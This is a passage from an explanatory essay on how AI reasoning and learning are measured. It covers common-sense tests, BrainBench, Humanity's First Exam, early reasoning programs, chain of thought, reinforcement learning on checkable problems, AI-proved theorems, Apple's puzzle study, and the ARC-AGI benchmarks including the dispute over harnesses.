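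The two rankings agreed well for some tasks. The models' ranking on WinoGrande had a correlation of 0.88 with their ranking on false beliefs, where 1 would mean identical order. Scores on the common-sense tests also helped predict results on false beliefs and physical events for model families left out of the calculation, but they were of little or inconsistent use for most other tasks. On average, a model's rank on a common-sense test differed by six places from its rank on another task. Shuffling 23 models at random would produce an average difference of about 7.7 places, so overall the tests ordered the models only slightly better than chance.

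Even the successful predictions may not have been about common sense specifically, since bigger and better-trained models tend to do better at everything. When Gevers and Daelemans controlled for a model's size, its family and its scores on unrelated tests, none of the correlations remained statistically significant. But with only 23 models, they could easily have missed a real effect, and some tasks had very few questions (one had 31). The models came from older families such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, so the results do not show how common sense varies among the best systems of 2026. The results do weaken the case for inferring that a model has common sense in general from a high score on one of these tests.

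### Questions designed to trip models up

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) takes the opposite approach, using 100 questions meant to be easy for people and hard for models. One question is whether to walk or sail to a boat repair dock 100 metres along the shore. The answer is to sail, because walking would leave the boat behind. The questions cover 20 categories and are based largely on mistakes that models were already known to make. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 80.3% when it could reason at length before answering. It got 74% of the questions right on every attempt. GPT-5.4 got 70.7% without extended reasoning, and GPT-4o, from 2024, got 39.7%.

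GPT-4o got every question of the boat-repair type wrong. Many of these questions offer two choices, so random guessing would have done better. Tang attributes the errors to models following a pattern that is usually right. People normally walk to a destination that is close, and the short distance is a stronger cue than the unstated need to bring the boat. The model has the relevant knowledge but doesn't apply it. People make this kind of mistake too, which is why trick questions work on them, but Tang did not measure how often people would get these questions wrong.

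Some of the questions are less clear-cut than intended. One asks whether someone whose internet connection is down should google the troubleshooting steps or call the provider. The expected answer is to call, but anyone with mobile data could search on a phone. The finer comparisons are also weakly supported. Tang describes ten attempts at each question, but the reported totals of 300 answers per model correspond to three attempts. With five questions in a category, each model would have given only 15 answers per category, and the claim that extended reasoning lowered Claude Opus's score on one kind of question by 20 points would rest on a difference of three answers.

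Models have improved quickly on similar tests. SimpleBench has over 200 multiple-choice questions about everyday physical and social situations, including deliberate tricks, and its designers intended ordinary people to outperform the best models on it. Nine people averaged 83.7% and Claude Fable scored 81.9%, a difference far too small to mean much with so few people. The test's website has since struck out its statement that people outperform every model. Newer models have largely overcome the common-sense failures that critics once treated as typical. They easily resolve the trophy sentence and have little trouble with the simple physical questions that GPT-3 got wrong.

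### Getting easy questions right every time

A model that usually gets easy questions right may still not do so reliably. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 544 simple questions in 136 families of four. Each family tests one skill, with slightly different details in each question. A model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on each of four attempts, for 16 correct answers in total. The best five of the 18 models tested got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try but passed only 85.8% of the families on average.

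*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had a single-try score of 97.8% and passed 92.4% of the families. If its errors were spread evenly and at random, it would have passed only about 70% (0.978¹⁶). Its errors must therefore cluster in a small number of families, while it is very dependable on the rest. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7%, so the leading models still differ considerably in reliability.

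Misperceived images accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. Images appear in 316 of the exam's 544 questions (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*), and extra reasoning helped much less on these questions than on text. Only 16 questions are categorized as common sense and physical reasoning, so the exam provides little evidence about common sense.

Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in the spring of 2026, so it was bound to be hard for models of that period. They also kept only questions that people found easy. According to Faisal, at least three of four human raters had answered each original question correctly, but the raters averaged only 90.8% on one attempt. The best models now beat that on a single try. The raters did not have to produce 16 correct answers in a row, so there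 is no human score to compare with the 85.8%.

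## How did machines learn to reason?

The Logic Theorist, the first well-known reasoning program, proved theorems in logic. Newell, Shaw and Simon designed it at the end of 1955, and in 1956 it began working through *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had tried to derive mathematics from logic. The program started from the theorem it had to prove and tried to match it to an axiom or an earlier theorem. One theorem states that if a statement implies its own negation, it is false: (p → ¬p) → ¬p. *Principia* has an axiom (a ∨ a) → a, where ∨ means "or". Replacing a with ¬p gives (¬p ∨ ¬p) → ¬p. *Principia* defines x → y as ¬x ∨ y, so ¬p ∨ ¬p is the same as p → ¬p, and the theorem follows.

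If no substitution worked, the program looked for something simpler to prove. To prove B, it could find a known theorem A → B and then try to prove A. The program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in *Principia*'s second chapter, one of them more neatly than Whitehead and Russell had. In January 1956 Simon told his students that he and Newell had invented "a thinking machine". When he made his forecast about chess in 1957, he also predicted that within ten years a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem".

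The General Problem Solver (GPS), which the same three men began in 1957, separated its method of reasoning from the subject it reasoned about. The program compared the current situation with the goal, picked a difference between them, and chose an action that reduces differences of that kind. If it couldn't take that action yet, making the action possible became a new goal. A parent who has to get a child to nursery school reasons the same way. The difference is distance, and driving reduces distance, but the car's battery is dead, so the next goal is to get a new battery.

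A 1969 book by George Ernst and Newell described eleven kinds of task that GPS could do, including integration and several puzzles. For each kind, someone had to list the objects and permitted moves, and write a table showing which moves reduce which differences. Nobody knew how to write such a table for most everyday problems. Longer problems also took far more searching, just as looking further ahead does in chess. Even in logic, a specialised method did better than one modelled on people. In 1958 the logician Hao Wang wrote a program that proved over 200 of *Principia*'s theorems in about three minutes of computing.

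### Writing out the steps

An LLM doesn't need anyone to write the table, because it reads the problem in ordinary language and pretraining has given it some sense of what to try next. Early LLMs were poor at problems with several steps. In January 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google found that LLMs did much better when the examples in the prompt included the working as well as the answer. With eight such examples, PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, went from solving 17.9% of a set of grade-school word problems to solving 56.9%. Models with fewer than about 100 billion weights gained little, because they wrote fluent steps that made no sense. A few months later, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues showed that adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt helped even without examples.

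The intermediate steps are known as a chain of thought. Suppose the problem is: "A school buys 23 boxes of 48 pencils and shares them equally among 6 classes. How many pencils does each class get?" A model that answers at once has to produce "184" straight after the question. It calculates each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers, so the multiplication and the division both have to fit into very little computation, and it may well produce a plausible wrong number instead. With a chain of thought, it writes:

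```
20 × 48 = 960
3 × 48 = 144
960 + 144 = 1,104
1,104 ÷ 6 = 184
```

Each line the model writes takes one easy operation, and attention lets the model read the earlier results. The text therefore works as scratch paper, and writing more of it also gives the model more computation.

Errors accumulate, however. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will get all four steps right 96% of the time, but a hundred steps only 37% of the time, unless it corrects its mistakes. The written steps may also differ from the calculation that produced the answer. In *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning*, a survey of more than 300 papers, Anand, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) warn that these steps can be rationalisations after the fact. Newer models also depend less on written steps. In its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports that the model can solve problems with fewer steps than its predecessor.

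### Training on answers that a program can check

Prompting only brought out abilities the model had learned in pretraining. The next advance was reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which OpenAI used for its o1 model in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed method for this kind of training in January 2025.

In DeepSeek's version, the model attempts the same problem several times, and a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training procedure then scores each attempt by subtracting the average reward from its reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success scores (1 − 0.25)/0.43 ≈ 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The procedure adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the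 successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing, so training needs problems that the model solves only some of the time.

DeepSeek's model learned to write longer chains of reasoning, check its work and start again when an approach failed, because attempts that did so succeeded more often. Nobody showed it good solutions or graded its individual steps. During training, its score on AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

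It isn't clear how much of this was new ability. In April 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared models before and after this kind of training. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but with hundreds of attempts the original models solved at least as many. The training seemed mostly to have made models more likely to produce good solutions they could already find, rather than enabling them to find new ones. But raising the chance of success from one in several hundred to one in two matters a lot in practice, especially on problems that need many such steps in a row.

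Models can also use more computation when answering, by writing for longer or making many attempts. The benefit of making many attempts depends on whether anything can pick out the good ones. If a model succeeds 10% of the time, 20 independent attempts will include a success with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, and a reliable checker can then find it. Without a checker, the model can choose its most common answer, but that answer will be wrong if the model makes the same mistake more often than it answers correctly.

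### From the olympiad to research mathematics

At the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. They read the problems in English and wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit. The year before, Google DeepMind's systems had reached a silver-medal score, but people had to translate the problems into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, and some solutions took up to three days.

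FrontierMath is harder. When the research institute Epoch AI introduced it in November 2024, the best models solved less than 2% of its problems. Its hardest set, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the current version of Tier 4, and the other models in OpenAI's comparison scored between 73.2% and 87.8%. FrontierMath problems require an answer that a program can check, such as a number, but not a proof.

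Models were proving new theorems by then. On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. Each had taken, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, reported that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, or about 6% of the problems attempted. Of the 372, 42% came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI had already withdrawn three of the results and repaired 14 others.

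Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that most of these results came from a single prompt. People chose the problems and checked or published the results, but the model did the mathematics in between. The three famous results that followed that autumn varied more in how much people contributed.

The 1991 local smoothing conjecture implies that a wave can focus very intensely only briefly. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. According to a Chinese news report, *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), an OpenAI model proved it in every dimension on 18 October 2026, and a Lean version followed the next day. The key step was a new auxiliary differential equation. The theorem also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room a needle needs to turn round. People had proved that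 conjecture in three dimensions only in 2025. Outside experts advised on how to release the proof. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls such manuscripts "raw research data" that people still have to turn into understanding.

**Matrix multiplication.** The schoolbook method for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n³ operations. If each table is split into four blocks, this method multiplies eight pairs of blocks. Volker Strassen found in 1969 that seven multiplications are enough, and repeating his method on ever smaller blocks takes about n^2.81 operations, because log₂7 ≈ 2.81. By 2024 others had lowered the exponent to about 2.371, and many researchers expected it to turn out to be 2. The computer scientist Chris Umans told Quanta Magazine (2021), "I want the exponent to be two because it's beautiful."

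The exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. On 2 October 2026, OpenAI published a proof that it is no higher, at least for complex numbers. The proof showed that fast methods exist without constructing one. Four weeks later, Pass (2026) constructed them explicitly in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*. On 24 November, OpenAI released a proof that no method can do better. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains that this second proof works by contradiction. If a faster method existed, certain networks that test whether the words in a list are all different could be compressed repeatedly until they were smaller than a separately proved minimum. OpenAI also formalised the exponent in Lean. Ignoring constant factors, multiplying two tables with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns takes a trillion operations by the schoolbook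 method and a billion at exponent 9/4. It would take 100 million at exponent 2.

**The Riemann hypothesis.** Bernhard Riemann suggested in 1859 that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that, if he was right, the number of primes up to any given size stays as close as possible to its expected value. In August 2026 an unreleased version of Claude tried to prove the hypothesis and found a related but lesser result. The paper on that result lists Claude as its author and credits people with posing the problem, guiding the work and explaining what it meant. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved than it had been a week earlier.

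Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November after months of work with Claude. Alpöge combined two ideas that worked in a simpler setting and found where to apply them. Claude then supplied some of the central constructions, and much of its technical work was in areas Alpöge had not mastered. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Versions in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, so he didn't publish one.

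The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day, after four checks. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people had compiled the code, and two independent tools had confirmed that it proves exactly that statement. Several proof checkers then accepted the proof. People do not yet understand it. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives the results of a separate check and a 265-page draft guide for human readers, which still relies on the Lean version for thirteen steps.

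Simon's forecast of an important new theorem had certainly come true by then, nearly sixty years after his deadline. Unlike the Logic Theorist, these models chose their own approaches to problems that nobody had put into a special notation for them.

### Apple's puzzles

The best-known experimental challenge to reasoning models, *The Illusion of Thinking*, came out in June 2025, a month before the olympiad results. Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested models on four puzzles that they could make harder without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three discs and 1,023 for ten.

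"The Illusion of Thinking" compared models that wrote long chains of thought with similar models that did not, such as the two modes of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better. The reasoning models did better at medium difficulty, and both kinds failed completely on the hardest puzzles. On the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy fell steeply at about eight discs. The reasoning models also wrote less as the puzzles neared the difficulty at which they failed, although they had room to write more. Giving them the solution method didn't help. Claude could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, but no more than five in a river-crossing puzzle with a much shorter solution, which suggested that it relied on having seen similar solutions in training.

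Alex Lawsen replied that the test itself caused some of the failures. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with fifteen discs takes 32,767 moves, and a model limited to 64,000 tokens can't write them all down. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would print the moves, models got it right. The river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of travellers had no solution with the boat provided, yet the Apple researchers had counted the models as failing them.

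The study was plainly mistaken on the second point, but the first explains only part of the result. A ten-disc solution takes about 10,000 tokens at ten tokens a move, which is well within the limit, and the models were already failing at that size. A Spanish group led by Iñaki Dellibarda Varela reran both puzzles in July 2025. Models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when the researchers used only solvable puzzles, but still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight discs.

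Small errors could account for much of that sharp fall. A model that makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time will finish eight discs without a mistake 77% of the time, and ten discs only 36% of the time. So the fall doesn't necessarily mean that the models lacked the method, though it does show that they couldn't carry it out reliably. People would also make a mistake somewhere in a thousand moves, but the Apple researchers didn't test people. Small errors don't explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder.

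Later systems have overcome the failure on long solutions. In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved the puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without error. They used a small OpenAI model, gave each move to a fresh copy, and settled each move by a vote. The result shows that models can execute a very long procedure. It does not show that this model could have organised the work itself, because people designed the harness and supplied the method.

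### The 2026 survey of failures

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys evidence from many earlier studies. It distinguishes failures that come from the basic design of LLMs, failures confined to a particular field, and unstable success, where a model solves a problem but fails on a slightly altered version. Models lose track of newer information when similar older information interferes, much more than people do. The order and wording of a question can change their answers. The survey also reports that models as advanced as GPT-4 had trouble with tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs that are trivial for children, and that later models passed the standard versions but still failed when small details changed.

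The survey appeared in February 2026 and relies on earlier experiments, so newer models have made some of it outdated. It lists inferring a rule from a few examples as a weakness of even advanced models, but GPT-6 Astra scores 95% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which test that ability. Another test hides eight similar items in a very long text and asks for a particular one. OpenAI reports a score of 100% on it for texts of up to about 500,000 tokens. This test resembles the survey's examples of interference, though it doesn't require a model to keep track of updates. Unstable success has lasted longer, and the best models still showed it on *Humanity's First Exam* in late 2026.

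### Does it carry over to questions that nobody can check?

Mathematics suits these methods unusually well because programs can check the work. A simple program can compare a numerical answer with the right one, and Lean can check a whole proof. A model can therefore practise on a vast number of problems without a human judge, then make many attempts at a new one and discard the failures. Programs could already check proofs of *Principia*'s theorems in 1956, but the Logic Theorist couldn't learn from the results.

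Until recently, such checks could not cover most mathematics because people had to translate proofs into Lean by hand. Models can now do the translation, so they can check much more of their own work. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes how this changed in 2026. In May, Meta tried to have AI translate 26 textbooks, but the translations were full of errors. In September, a group of Anthropic's models translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and by November they could do it in 30 hours.

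Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including improving AI itself (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). He also points out that people had often named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI, which makes it hard to argue that the models had only solved problems that happened to be easy for them. He calls the proof a warning but doesn't treat it as sufficient for general intelligence.

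Many questions have answers that can't be checked automatically, such as whether a biography is fair or whether a company should open a second office. Developers can train models on such questions by having another model grade the answers against a list of criteria, but a persuasive wrong answer may get a good grade, whereas the proof checker Lean would reject a wrong proof however persuasive it was. Developers also hope that reasoning learned on checkable problems carries over to other questions, since checking one's assumptions and going back after a mistake are useful in almost any subject.

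There is some evidence that gains in mathematical reasoning don't always carry over to other subjects. In July 2025 Maggie Huan and colleagues trained one model on mathematics alone in two ways. Reinforcement learning also improved its results on other subjects, while training it to imitate worked solutions often made them worse. They also examined more than 20 reasoning models from other developers, and most had improved in mathematics without improving much elsewhere. Anand and colleagues argue that LLM reasoning is "a family of scaffolded behaviors" rather than one ability. If they are right, a great advance in proving theorems won't necessarily bring much improvement in other tasks, such as judging a witness's honesty.

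OpenAI's own figures suggest progress has been uneven. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the score on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from 83.0% to 97.6%, and the score on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks rose from 78.5% to 100%. On HealthBench Professional, where another model grades written answers to medical questions, the score rose only from 60.5% to 63.4%. An index that combines many kinds of test barely rose, from 60.9 to 61.2.

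The pattern isn't perfect, because scores on one set of software tasks rose by less than two points, even though programs can test that work too. Points on different tests also aren't equivalent. OpenAI trained Astra specifically for professional work as well, so a gain in that area may not have come from practice at mathematics.

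## What happened to the tests built to measure learning on unfamiliar tasks?

When a developer trains a model on mathematics and its mathematics score rises, the increase doesn't show how well the model would learn something its developer never prepared it for. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) defined intelligence as efficiency in learning because developers can make a system skilled at a task without making it better at learning. They can build in knowledge of the task, as Deep Blue's designers did, or supply enormous amounts of practice. Chollet's extreme case is a program that stores situations with good responses and handles each new situation by looking up the most similar stored one. With unlimited practice data, it could master any video game but would be no better at learning the next one.

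Chollet thought people had misjudged chess as evidence of intelligence because humans have to learn it. A person who can learn chess can learn many other things, but the same doesn't follow for a machine that acquired the skill in another way. He concluded that the only skill that demonstrates intelligence is the skill of learning many kinds of new task. If he was right, chess and theorem proving could never have been sufficient evidence of general intelligence, but a good enough test of learning might be.

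### Intelligence as a ratio

Chollet's measure compares what a system learns to do with what it had to work with. For a single task, the idea is:

```
skill × difficulty of generalising
──────────────────────────────────
   prior knowledge + experience
```

The full formula averages this over a chosen range of tasks T:

```
I = Avg over T of [ ω · θ · Σ p(C) · D / (P + E) ]
```

Here θ is the skill level a task requires and ω is how much we value reaching it. C is a course of training that gets the system to that level, and p(C) is the probability of that course. The sum runs over all such courses, so a system scores lower if it succeeds only some of the time. D, P and E stand for difficulty, prior knowledge and experience.

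Chollet defines these last three by the lengths of computer programs. If the shortest program that does a task well enough is 1,000 bits long, a system whose starting state supplies 100 of those bits has P = 0.1. If it takes in 400 bits of relevant new information during training, E = 0.4. D is the fraction of the full solution still missing when the starting system is combined with the shortest program that would have got every training case right. If 300 bits are missing, D = 0.3 and the ratio is 0.3/(0.1 + 0.4) = 0.6. A slower learner might need to receive the same information several times, and each time would count toward E. If that raised E to 1.4, the ratio would be 0.2. A system with the whole solution built in has D = 0, so its ratio is 0.

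Nobody can apply the formula exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does a task. Chollet therefore made a practical test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now called ARC-AGI-1.

### A grid puzzle

ARC-AGI-1 has 1,000 puzzles. Each shows about three pairs of input and output grids, then a new input grid for which the solver must draw the output. The grids measure up to 30 by 30 cells and use ten colours. Chollet used no words, arrows or pictures of everyday things. The puzzles rely only on knowledge that people have from birth or early childhood, such as small numbers, simple geometry, and the idea that objects persist and some of them pursue goals.

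Here is a much smaller version of one of his puzzles, with R for a red square and B for a blue one:

```
example 1:   R . . . B   →   . . . R B
example 2:   . R . B .   →   . . R B .
example 3:   B . . R .   →   B R . . .
test:        . B . . R   →   ?
```

Moving red three squares to the right explains only the first example. Moving it right until it touches blue explains the first two, but in the third, red moves left. Moving red towards blue until they touch fits all three and gives `. B R . .` for the test.

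A program can look for such a rule by combining basic operations, like moving and recolouring, and keeping the combinations that reproduce every example. A set of 100 operations already gives 100 million four-step sequences. The winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, used this kind of search and solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles.

Chollet suggested that a program as good as people at the ARC puzzles could learn a wide range of human tasks from a handful of demonstrations. That would have made ARC close to a sufficient test, but he called the claim "highly speculative" and compared it to Newell's disappointed hopes for chess. Nobody had checked whether ARC scores predicted success at anything else, and he warned that a program might be able to solve the puzzles through some unintelligent shortcut.

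### Five years for the first test, under two for the next

The table shows how people and machines have done on the three generations of the test. The latest scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Test | Released | People | Early AI score | Best in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | Two testers scored 97% and 98% | About 20% (2020) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | At least two people solved each puzzle | 24% (2025 competition) | 95.8% |
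| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | At least two people finished each game | 0.5% (at launch) | 100% |

Scaling up pretraining did little to raise ARC-AGI-1 scores, so the kind of few-shot learning GPT-3 showed was not enough for these puzzles. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7% within the test's cost limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute.

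ARC-AGI-2 kept the format but used rules with more steps. People took about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with 30 for the first version. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at 81 cents a puzzle. The company Poetiq raised this to 54%, at $31 a puzzle, with software that had the model check and revise its answers. GPT-5.6 reached 92.5% in July 2026, and GPT-6.2 reached 95.8% in November. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that soon afterwards four teams passed the 85% needed for the competition's grand prize, using small, open systems that run offline. Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%.

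Some of this success may come from training on large numbers of similar puzzles. In 2019 Chollet wrote that a good test should avoid tasks for which new examples can be generated at will. By 2025 models could invent ARC-style puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the results, potentially by the million. The ARC Prize Foundation's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) argues that this had happened, deliberately or not. As evidence, it reports that a Gemini 3 model referred to the colours that ARC assigns to the numbers in its grids, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. This shows that ARC material was in the training data, but it doesn't show how much that material raised the score. The foundation also accepts that reasoning models have some real ability to adapt to new tasks.

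A system can get a moderate score on ARC-AGI-1 without broad abilities. Chollet and his co-authors describe a network with only 7 million weights that solved 45% of the puzzles in that test and 8% of those in ARC-AGI-2. It wasn't a language model and had no other abilities. Aguilera Briones similarly argues that the whole approach may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

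### Games without instructions

Chollet had suggested in 2019 that a better test would let the test-taker try things out and would measure how much feedback it needed. ARC-AGI-3 comes close to that. It consists of 135 small games, 25 of them public and the rest hidden. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours, has up to five keys and an undo button, and can sometimes click on a cell. The player isn't told what the keys do or how to win. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine the game's rules in harder ways. In the game cd82, one key turns a container and another dips it in paint, and the player has to work out that the aim is to reproduce a pattern shown in the corner.

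ARC Prize selected the games by testing them on nearly 500 members of the public in San Francisco, usually ten per game. It kept a game only if at least two people finished it on their first attempt. It paid each participant $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they finished.

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) put human performance at 100% and that of leading AI models at 0.26%. The human figure means that every game could be finished by someone, but an average person can't finish them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, of which only 145 (42%) reached the end. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of 14 finished another. The hidden games are harder. In a forum post, momom2 called the contrast between 100% and under 1% "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize had chosen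 its measure to get a striking result. The launch comparison did exaggerate the gap between models and ordinary people, though there was plainly a gap.

The score depends on how many moves a player makes, since someone who understands a game quickly wastes few. ARC Prize ranks the people who completed a level by their number of moves and takes the middle one as the baseline. The AI's score for that level is the baseline divided by its own number of moves, squared. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives an example with a baseline of 10 moves:

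- 10 moves score (10/10)² = 100%.
- 20 moves score (10/20)² = 25%.
- 100 moves score (10/100)² = 1%.

A model can score up to 115% on a level, so efficient play on one level can make up for slightly wasteful play on another. Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. A model that finishes only the first four levels of a five-level game can score at most (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 66.7%, however few moves it made. Only moves in the game count, so a model can think for any length of time between them.

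Because of the squaring, a model that finished levels inefficiently could still score very low, but the models of spring 2026 often failed outright. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded games by the two models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. In the game cd82, Claude Opus 4.7 worked out within six moves that one key turned the container and another dipped it, but it never combined these facts into a plan. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about combining keys for the arcade game Breakout. In another game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level while misunderstanding what clicking did, then made the same mistake in the second level and got stuck.

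A model could do well on the older puzzles and still do badly on these games. Inkling 2 Small, released in November 2026, scored 81.7% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but 2.55% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Some models are evidently much better at inferring a rule from finished examples than at finding out for themselves what they need to know.

### GPT-6 Astra

Scores rose quickly over the summer. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% two weeks later. On 2 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which ARC Prize had tested on the 55 hidden games it uses for commercial models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results from two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects the model to the game and determines what information the model keeps between moves. The table shows three of the six levels of reasoning effort that ARC Prize tried, with the cost of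 each run.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra made fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize said it had expected the number of moves to keep distinguishing people from AI even after AI could finish the games. Instead, once a leading model understood a game, it usually played about as efficiently as people do.

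In the recordings, Astra kept track of a game by writing itself notes in a shorthand it had made up, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for changes to two coloured mechanisms. When another harness let it run code, it wrote programs for each game, including one that predicted the movements of patrolling guards.

People were still far cheaper. The 99.9% run cost about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. The foundation estimated that the energy a player's brain used per game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. Astra's advantage is therefore that it had to try out less, and that advantage disappears if efficiency includes money or energy.

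### The dispute over the harness

ARC Prize originally excluded harnesses from official scores because it wanted to measure the model without strategies that people had worked out for these games. In its early tests, a harness built at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The foundation concluded that the model could read the grids well enough and that strategies made for known games did not carry over to others. However, *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception limits scores more than planning does.

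By July, models with elaborate harnesses could nearly solve the public games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that has models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% with the harness and 13% on the same games without it. Both the method and the 95% score were for public games, so the result is weak evidence of how well models handle unfamiliar ones.

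OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed Sol's poor showing largely to lost memory. The standard harness discards a model's private reasoning after each move and keeps only the notes it writes. OpenAI's more modest change was an adapter with one setting that keeps the private reasoning and another that condenses the record when it grows too long. Any developer can use both settings, and the adapter contains no advice about the games.

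The standard harness is the same for every company's model, so 62.7% should be compared with Sol's 7.8%. It also measures whether a model can tell what it will need later and write it down. The adapter result measures how well Astra learns a game when it can remember its own thinking, as the people in the study could. The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, though ARC Prize believes a future AGI should manage with the standard harness too. ARC Prize now publishes both scores. GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% in November came with the adapter, according to Faisal.

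TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* rightly objected to news reports, including TNW's own, that compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. But its headline overstates the harness's effect. Astra scored eight times as much as Sol in the standard harness, while the same two settings only tripled Sol's score, so most of the improvement came from the model.

Good record-keeping also helps much smaller systems. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that tests its guesses about a game in short bursts of moves and keeps files of confirmed rules and rejected ideas. The agent ran an open model on a single graphics processor without internet access and scored 75.56% on a public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. But people designed that procedure for these games, so they deserve part of the credit for the score.

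### Can a changing test mark the arrival of AGI?

ARC Prize called Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation, but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", a label OpenAI was more willing to use. ARC Prize's reason was that the games are small and closed. Unlike most problems outside games, they are deterministic, so the same move in the same situation always has the same effect, and each has a fixed goal that a player can reach.

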